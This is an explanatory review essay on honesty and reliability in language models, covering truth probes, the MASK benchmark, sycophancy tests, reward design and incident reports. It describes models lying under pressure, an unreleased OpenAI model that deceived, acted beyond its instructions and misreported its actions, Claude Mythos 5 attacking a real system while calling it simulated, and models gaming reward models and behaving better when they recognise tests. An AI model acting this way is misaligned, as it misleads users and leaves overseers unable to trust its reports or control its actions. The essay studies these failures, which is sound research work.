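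One assumption is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no place for a statement about which the model has no information. Another is that the labels people give to statements match what the model has learned. People can label "Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, but a model that has never encountered Bissau can't represent the sentence as false. The third is that the signal of truth or falsehood is at the end of the sentence, although it may be strongest at an earlier word.

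Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some were true, some were false, and some used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Existing probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. They also did worse on topics they hadn't been trained on, and in some settings they were less accurate than asking the model directly.

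The researchers' own probe uses every word and has separate detectors for true, false and neither. It was more accurate than the existing probes and worked better on new topics. The directions it found for truth and falsehood weren't exact opposites, and statements with invented names produced a distinct signal. This is some evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models have no internal way to represent a lack of knowledge.

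The comparison partly favours the new probe because its developers designed it for three categories and had to adapt the older two-category probes. Invented names may also be a poor substitute for real gaps in knowledge. "Staakess" looks unfamiliar, so the third signal could reflect the strangeness of the word rather than a lack of evidence about a city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers should check these results with more natural examples. The new probe still learns from labels that people supplied, so the problem with Bissau partly remains.

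Researchers can test whether a signal affects a model's output by changing the model's internal state. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved that state along the direction each probe had found and measured how much more the probability of the correct words changed than that of random words. Their own probe had the largest effect, at 0.439 on a standardised scale. An older probe, TTPD, reached 0.411 despite working poorly on new topics, so a direction can influence a model's answers without being a general signal of truth.

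### Representing truth and being governed by it

Even a perfect truth signal wouldn't make a model truthful. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the signal developed because it helped the model predict falsehoods. After detecting a false statement, the model lowered the probability of the correct attribute for the next subject. Similarly, a novelist who knows a lot about medicine can write convincing dialogue for a quack, and studying more medicine would make the dialogue more convincing but no more truthful.

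Pretraining rewards a model for using the signal in whatever way fits the text, so the model learns to continue an encyclopedia article with facts and a conspiracy theory with more falsehoods. Later training can link the signal more closely to what the model writes, and the experiments that changed internal states suggest that some link already exists. But if raters reward agreement with the user, training could also teach a model to write text that contradicts the signal, while leaving the signal itself intact.

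A model can therefore write a false statement for two reasons. It might represent the falsehood as true, like the passer-by with the outdated map, or represent it as false and write it anyway, like the accountant with the bonus. Better information would help only in the first case.

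## Tests and incidents in which truth competes with another goal

To separate honesty from accuracy in language models, researchers first ask a model about a fact in neutral conditions and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then check whether it gives the same answer when it has an incentive to give a different one.

### Lying under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test items on this plan. One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the true figure was 11.4%. Each item includes a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to give the model a reason to say something false. For the poverty rate, such a prompt could ask for a press release in which a government boasts that it has almost ended poverty.

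The researchers also ask the model the question neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. A second language model reads all the responses and records the definite answer, if any, in each. A program then compares the answers.

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
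| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

Accuracy depends only on the neutral answer, and honesty only on whether the two answers match. In the last row, the model's neutral answer about the poverty rate is wrong and its other answer contradicts it, so the other answer is true but counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to be accepted as true. They chose situations in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, such as grant proposals and press statements, instead of checking the intention in each case. They left out obvious fiction. They also avoided prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its mind in response.

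Ten leading models from early 2025 or earlier lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the items. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 lied on 42.9% and o3-mini on 48.6%. Ignorance doesn't explain these rates, because highly capable models tended to be right on more than 70% of the propositions when asked neutrally.

The honesty score is the share of items without a lie, so it also counts evasive responses and items on which the model has no consistent belief. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4% must therefore include at least 27 points from items on which it was neither lying nor explicitly honest.

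People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time. The researchers also sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure and asked about its earlier statement, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. These checks support the general finding, but the labels contain enough error that a difference of a few points between two models means little.

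Telling two older Llama models to be honest and truthful raised their honesty by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. The instruction contained no facts, so the models must already have been able to give some honest answers that they weren't giving.

A person who asks for a misleading press release knows that it is misleading, so a model that writes it is helping the user deceive other people rather than deceiving the user. MASK includes both situations, and no single type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. In both, something other than truth determined the model's statement. But the lie rates don't measure how often a model will withhold the right answer from a user who just wants that answer.

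### Training computation and honesty

Ren and colleagues measured how accuracy and honesty varied with training computation across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Models trained with more computation usually knew more, but they also tended to lie more often under pressure. Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.87 between computation and accuracy and −0.60 between computation and honesty.

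Tests that only check answers against the facts can hide this difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated the misconceptions more often, and then rose with still larger models. Ren and colleagues point out that developers often present such scores as evidence of honesty, although a model can improve its score just by learning more facts.

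The negative correlation is good evidence that honesty doesn't come automatically with knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest, because the 27 models also had different later training. Suppose one developer makes two small models with honesty scores of 70 and 75, and another makes two much larger ones with scores of 50 and 55. Each developer's larger model is more honest than its smaller one, yet the rank correlation between size and honesty across all four is −0.6. Ren and colleagues think that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and later training, not only from capabilities gained in pretraining. The sample is also small. Even if the 27 models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.8 and −0.3.

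The scoring may also work against larger models. A model can't lie on an item if it has no consistent belief about it, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent beliefs more often. If a small model has a consistent belief on half of the items and lies on 60% of those, its overall lie rate is 30%. If a larger model has a consistent belief on 90% of the items and lies on 50% of those, its overall rate is 45%, even though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief.

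A further analysis supports the view that honesty depends on something other than knowledge. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued the honest outcomes. Models that valued them more lied less often on MASK. This is only another correlation, but it suggests that honesty depends partly on a model's values, which training could change without teaching the model any new facts.

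Newer models may behave differently, although honesty tests have become harder to interpret. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than OpenAI's earlier model Sol. Astra also recognised substantially more often, in its own reasoning, that it was being tested. If it behaves better because it recognises the test, its score will overstate its honesty elsewhere. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by keeping placeholder names such as "John Doe" and other signs of artificiality out of their scenarios.

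### Giving way to a mistaken user

In an ordinary conversation, the pressure may come from a user who is sure of something false. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, University of Arizona researchers tested seven models in long conversations: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined how readily each model reaffirmed repeated false statements, how it responded to increasingly argumentative prompts, and whether it corrected its errors when given a second chance.

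GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, which the team called "reverberation". The senior author, the cardiologist Marvin Slepian, warned that the advice a doctor followed from such a model could depend on when in the conversation they acted.

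DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Its ranking therefore reflects the difficulty of scoring those answers as well as any real tendency to give way.

Changing an answer after an objection isn't always a failure, since the objection is itself some evidence. Suppose that users object to 10% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model was 90% sure of an answer, an objection should lower its confidence to

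$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.6}=60\%,$$

and it should keep the answer. If it was only 70% sure, its confidence should fall to 28%, and it should change its mind. When the same user repeats the objection without a new argument, the model has little further reason to move. A model that gives way on an obscure topic may therefore be responding sensibly to its own ignorance, whereas one that gives way on the fifth repetition, about something it knew well, is more likely to be putting agreement before truth.

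The best results in the Arizona study came from four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) that corrected their errors every time they had a second opportunity. However, a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would do equally well. To tell whether a model is learning from correction or just agreeing with the questioner, testers have to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones and count how often the model changes each.

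The evidence of a competing goal is stronger when the model demonstrably knows that its output is false. *When helpfulness backfires* examined illogical requests for medical information, such as a request for a leaflet telling patients to replace a drug with the same drug under another name. It found that models put helpfulness before honesty and critical reasoning, and produced false information even when they knew it was incorrect. It infers that models are probably even worse at resisting subtler false requests. That seems likely, but some of those failures would have a different cause, because a model may not notice a subtle mistake.

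### An agent's account of its own work

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to report its actions accurately.

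A false account of this kind could arise in two ways. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to run every test before changing some software, and the agent skips half of them but reports that all passed. It may have lost track of which tests it ran during a long job. Or it may have represented the tests as skipped and still reported success because the task seemed to require it. Only the second case would be deception in MASK's sense.

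The record of the agent's actions shows whether the report is false, but not which explanation is correct. Jain's description suggests competing goals. To check, a tester could give the record to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether all the tests ran. If the copy reliably answers no, the agent probably had the information it needed and something else shaped its report.

Ray notes that OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other kinds of work. The cancellation means the company did not treat ability in those fields as a substitute for truthful reporting.

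### Evidence that a model explains away

A competing goal can affect what a model appears to conclude as well as what it tells people. Anthropic described a case in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's system. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to a real public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning trace that its surroundings were simulated.

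Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing each output from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies rated 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real the other 27%. At one point, it wrote that a protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

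The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, and the copies hadn't read the instructions describing a simulation. A model that had read those instructions would have good reason to disregard how realistic an output looked.

But independent signs that an environment is real should add up. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its surroundings are real, then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. Ten doublings raise the odds from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, or 91%. Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen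 to roughly 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software.

Answers also depended on the audience. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers said the answer would be a private note. The evidence about the outside world was the same in both conditions, so answers based only on that evidence wouldn't have changed.

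Anthropic also edited the record just before the model committed to the upload and let the model continue from there. Stronger signs of a real environment raised the share of traces in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time in either case. It stopped using the original route only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the continuations.

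MASK might miss this kind of failure because it tests for a gap between a model's beliefs and its statements. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and only weak signs that its statements differed from its internal state. The model may have reached the conclusion that suited its task and then reported it sincerely. The comparison with copies that had no stake in the task exposed the problem.

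Capability alone probably did not determine the behaviour in these incidents. Another model, an unreleased research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. It wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, but it stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, and it later described its reasoning as biased. It may have stopped partly by luck, since it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran the episode from earlier points.

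Anthropic first reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. An automated monitor that reads reasoning traces would also have missed the incident, because the same statements led it to treat the environment as a simulation.

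### Invented court cases

Language models produce many falsehoods even when no other goal competes with truth. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Court citations are prone to this kind of error. They follow a rigid format of party names, volume, page and year, so a model can learn to produce convincing ones from thousands of examples. Whether a particular decision exists is an arbitrary fact, like a stranger's birthday, so a model that has learned to guess will fill in the names and numbers even if there is no such decision.

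Guessing is the better explanation for ChatGPT's fictitious citations, because nothing suggests that it represented the decisions as fictitious and cited them anyway. To show that it did, a researcher would have to ask about the same citations neutrally and find that the model consistently rejected them. The lawyer's request may still have contributed. Asking for decisions that support an argument implies that they exist, and a model trained to be helpful may be less likely to reply that it can't find any.

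The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other fabricated material. By November 2025, it listed more than 500 decisions. Because it includes only court decisions, it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them.

### What incident records leave out

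A total of 500 also isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. If the number of recorded cases doubles in a year while the number of AI-assisted documents triples, the rate per document has fallen by a third. Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented citations, which would raise the count even if models had improved.

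People also contribute to the errors. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the decisions before filing, and a correctly configured test would have kept Mythos 5 off the internet. Incidents therefore depend on the people and safeguards around a model as well as on the model itself. A law firm that checks every citation could have fewer incidents with an unreliable model than a careless firm has with a much better one.

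Companies and journalists determine what becomes public. OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Even published results can be hard to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra contained "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and omitted the number of questions. The number matters because a model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of 3%, while the same result on 10,000 questions would make a rate above 0.03% unlikely.

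Public incident monitors reflect what the press chooses to report. *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, pairs an AI-generated summary with a classification based on a news article. The entry concerns a model that might find and exploit unknown software flaws, and it involves no false statement. Counting such entries to measure dishonesty would mix several different problems.

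Anthropic's first scan of its own records covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A second scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity. Most of those transcripts never put a model in a situation where it had to choose between its task and evidence of a real target, so the count doesn't show how often models act harmfully when they face that choice. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true.

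## Training objectives that target reliability

Developers can't count on careful users or correctly configured tests, so they also try to make models more reliable through training. Most of their methods change what the model is rewarded for, which may be a correct final answer, correct steps, an accurate statement of confidence or an honest account of what it did.

### Rewarding the final answer

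*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an unusually pure use of outcome rewards. The developers took a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but not for the content of the reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training program then gave each attempt a score, called its advantage, that compared its reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

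$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, within limits on how much one update can change the model. Rare successes count for more, so if only one attempt is right, it scores 3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

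After 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's traces grew longer, and it began to recheck its work without any examples of how to do so. The traces also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek later addressed both problems with further training.

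This method can reward bad reasoning. Suppose a model has to add 14, 28 and 35. It writes that 14 + 28 is 43, which is one too many, and then that 43 + 35 is 77, which is one too few. The answer, 77, is correct, so the attempt earns the full reward and training makes both false steps more probable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Native Reasoning Models* that the objective reinforces any trace that produces a correct answer.

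Errors in a reasoning trace seldom cancel to give the right answer, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that outcome rewards favour valid traces on average. They mainly assumed that a valid trace leads to the right answer more often than a flawed one. Suppose 40% of a model's traces are valid, and valid traces give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.54. Valid traces have an average advantage of 0.72 and flawed ones −0.48, so valid traces become more common. But a third of the right answers come from flawed traces, and the update strengthens those traces as much as valid ones with right answers.

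Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail. If a model has a shortcut that matches the answer key more often than its careful reasoning, training will favour the shortcut. The reward also stops favouring valid reasoning once all 16 of the model's answers to a question are right. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, and after 180 steps nearly all its answers to the easier training questions were correct, yet a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

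### Whether outcome rewards add ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

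After reinforcement learning, more problems had a success rate near 100% and fewer had a rate of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. The original model was already likely to write the trained models' solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had concentrated the models' output on solutions they could already produce.

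Such concentration can greatly improve reliability. The table follows an imaginary model on ten problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each problem | 30% on all ten | 95% on eight, 0% on two |
| Average success on one attempt | 30% | 76% |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | practically 100% | 80% |
| Problems solved four times out of four | 0.8% | 65% |

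The model can no longer solve two of the problems, but it is far better for someone who needs a dependable answer. A mathematician with a proof checker and plenty of computing time might prefer the original model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run that raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those shares are consistent with a 30-problem test, on which the loss would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

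Wen and colleagues objected that many attempts allow lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted a success only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model outperformed the original on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier tests, probably because the original could already solve most of the problems. Training brought no improvement on a test with many physics questions.

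This shows that guessing inflated the original model's AIME scores, but guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues had read the original model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. They also found the same crossover in programming, where guessing rarely produces a program that passes all the tests.

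In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning models they started from. To find where the gains came from, Yang split each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right after finishing, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight finished attempts.

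With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers more often accounted for 82% of the change. The original models often ran out of tokens, and they closed most of the gap in finishing when given 64,000. Sixteen of the 20 models had been trained with limits that their originals rarely reached. All 16 were right more often than their originals on the physics problems they finished, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Solving previously unsolved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets.

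Yang then looked for the step that made the difference when a trained model was right more often than the original model. A random sample of problems that the original solved one to four times out of eight contained 26 such steps, and the original had written every one of them in at least one attempt. In 17 cases, it had written the step in a failed attempt but hadn't carried it through. This is good evidence that training made the models better at using abilities they already had. The main physics set contained only problems that a similar untrained model could sometimes solve, which limited the room for new abilities, but a harder set without this restriction gave a similar result.

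*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research that traces the improvement from reinforcement learning to a small number of tokens that determine how the reasoning proceeds. Replacing the original model's tokens at those points with the trained model's recovers most of the improvement.

Other experiments have found new abilities after training. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and after three rounds of training its best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in sixteen. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised the share of school mathematics problems it solved, both in one attempt and within 32 attempts. When the model had first been trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly concentrated its output on answers it could already produce. The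 original models might have caught up if given hundreds of attempts, which neither test allowed, but the large gap in *KARL* makes that less likely.

The update rule explains why new abilities are hard to gain. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will include a success, and the rest provide nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure, like a sequence of easier problems, before rewards can help. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's traces widened the range of problems a model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the current method mostly preserves that range, and considers the method unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2.

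The problems whose success rate falls to zero matter more for reliability than this dispute does. The model has become consistently wrong on them, and an outcome reward does not train it to warn the user.

### Invented tools

Training a model to reason can also make it less reliable in other ways. In *The Reasoning Trap*, which first appeared in 2025, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents invent tools they don't have. In one test, the agent has no tools, and a user asks for something like the current time in a named village. In the other, the agent has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The right response in both is to admit that it can't help. Each test has 296 requests, and a language model judges the responses.

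The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. One version acted directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. They then tried two remedies on the second version.

| Model | Invented a tool when it had none | Failed with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
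| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after training on honest examples | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The last remedy trained the model on pairs of responses. In some pairs, a tool was missing, and the model stated this in the better response. The training also included pairs in which the tool was available and the better response used it, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to refuse. This prevented many cases of invented tools, but the model lost almost half of its gains on tool-use tasks and still invented tools more often than before the reinforcement learning.

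Training on school mathematics alone also increased the inventions, so practice with tools wasn't the only cause. The model's general ability to follow instructions fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 on one test. The mathematics training changed the model's internal states little for mathematics problems but much more for requests involving tools, which fits the change in behaviour but doesn't prove what caused it.

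Yin and colleagues associate the problem most closely with reasoning itself. However, the version that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, so its greater success might have made it more likely to call them. Their evidence from other models is mixed. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate of inventing tools only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses, but its failures with an irrelevant tool rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. The low rates of invention for Qwen3 also suggest that reasoning models don't necessarily invent tools nine times out of ten. The researchers tried only two remedies, so their experiments don't support the paper's claim that reducing these inventions "unavoidably" makes a model less useful. The experiments do show that a model's scores can double on the task it is trained on while it becomes much worse at indicating what it can't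 do.

### Rewarding each step

A process reward could catch the two cancelling errors in the sum above, because it would reject 14 + 28 = 43 whatever the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in school mathematics. Both produced about the same number of correct answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

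*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, used people's judgements of individual solution steps to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.98, the solution scores 0.82. If one step's probability falls to 0.2, the score drops to 0.17.

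Lightman and colleagues trained a model on solutions whose steps people had labelled up to the first mistake. These labels add information beyond the final answer only when a solution is wrong, by showing where the reasoning failed. When the model chose among many solutions to competition problems, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained on final answers. The test covered only the choice between finished solutions, so it didn't establish that rewarding correct steps would improve the model that writes the solutions.

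Labels for individual steps are expensive. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual method needs a collection of solutions with the first error marked in each. It explains that labelling stops at the first error because, after a mistake, it may be unclear what would make the next step correct. For instance, if a solution contains the error 14 + 28 = 43, the next step 43 + 35 = 78 is valid arithmetic but leads to a wrong total.

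A cheaper method has a model continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. If a model corrects the mistake in 14 + 28 = 43 and reaches the right answer in six of eight attempts, the false step scores 0.75. A correct step in a very difficult problem may score zero because the model can't solve the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists poor estimates and the difficulty of defining a good step among the weaknesses of process rewards. The main advantages of process rewards are more frequent feedback and more control over the reasoning.

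The reward model is another source of error. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. A model trained against a reward model for long enough may learn to produce wrong arguments that the reward model scores highly.

### Trained proof graders

DeepSeek returned to learned graders for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, itself a language model, that looks for faults in a proof and scores it. A verifier trained only to match experts' scores could learn to give a bad proof a low score while citing faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore added a second check, called meta-verification, to assess whether the cited faults were real. DeepSeek reported that this greatly reduced invented faults.

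The verifier's score then becomes the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also earns a reward for assessing its own proofs accurately, which encourages it to repair faulty ones before submitting them. As the proofs improve, they become harder to grade, so DeepSeek spends more computation on checking them and trains the verifier further on the results, without new human labels.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition when it could write and check many proofs. This is strong evidence that a learned grader can support very advanced reasoning, but it's unclear how much of the score came from the new rewards and how much from the extra attempts and checking.

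Even a good grader can have trouble with hard problems. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If a tenth of the proofs it receives are valid, about 32% of those it accepts will be flawed. If only one in a hundred is valid, about 84% will be. Training can make this worse by increasing whichever kind of flawed proof gets through. A verifier that improves along with the writer reduces the risk, but two models with similar training may share a misconception. A formal proof checker avoids this problem for proofs written in a language it can process.

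Outside mathematics and programming, there may be no checker. Wang and colleagues reward a trace by how much it raises the model's probability of producing a reference answer, compared with having no trace. A trace that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.4. This method extends reinforcement learning to ordinary questions and answers, and it improved models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on several reasoning tests. But like an outcome reward, it reinforces any mistake in the reference answer.

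### Rewarding accurate confidence

An outcome reward pays the same for a lucky guess as for a certain answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one costs $q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

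$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right, which earns $p^2$ on average. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns an average of 0.49, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

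Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only $-(q-c)^2$, a model that accurately stated 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive no penalty. The choice of penalty matters too. If the logarithmic penalty often used in forecasting replaced the squared error in the full reward, a model that accurately stated 50% confidence would have an expected reward of $0.5-\ln 2$, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still score 0. The squared error never exceeds 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled penalties with such a limit avoid this problem.

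They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. The table gives results on these questions and average results across six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. As in the agent tests, random confidence ratings would score about 0.50 on discrimination.

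| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere | Discrimination elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Confidence-based reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

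The model trained with the outcome reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These results are what one would expect from a model whose confidence is always close to 100%. The confidence-based reward almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to consider its uncertainty did. Asking the outcome-trained model to do this lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence-trained model had an error of only 0.09 even when it was stopped from considering its uncertainty.

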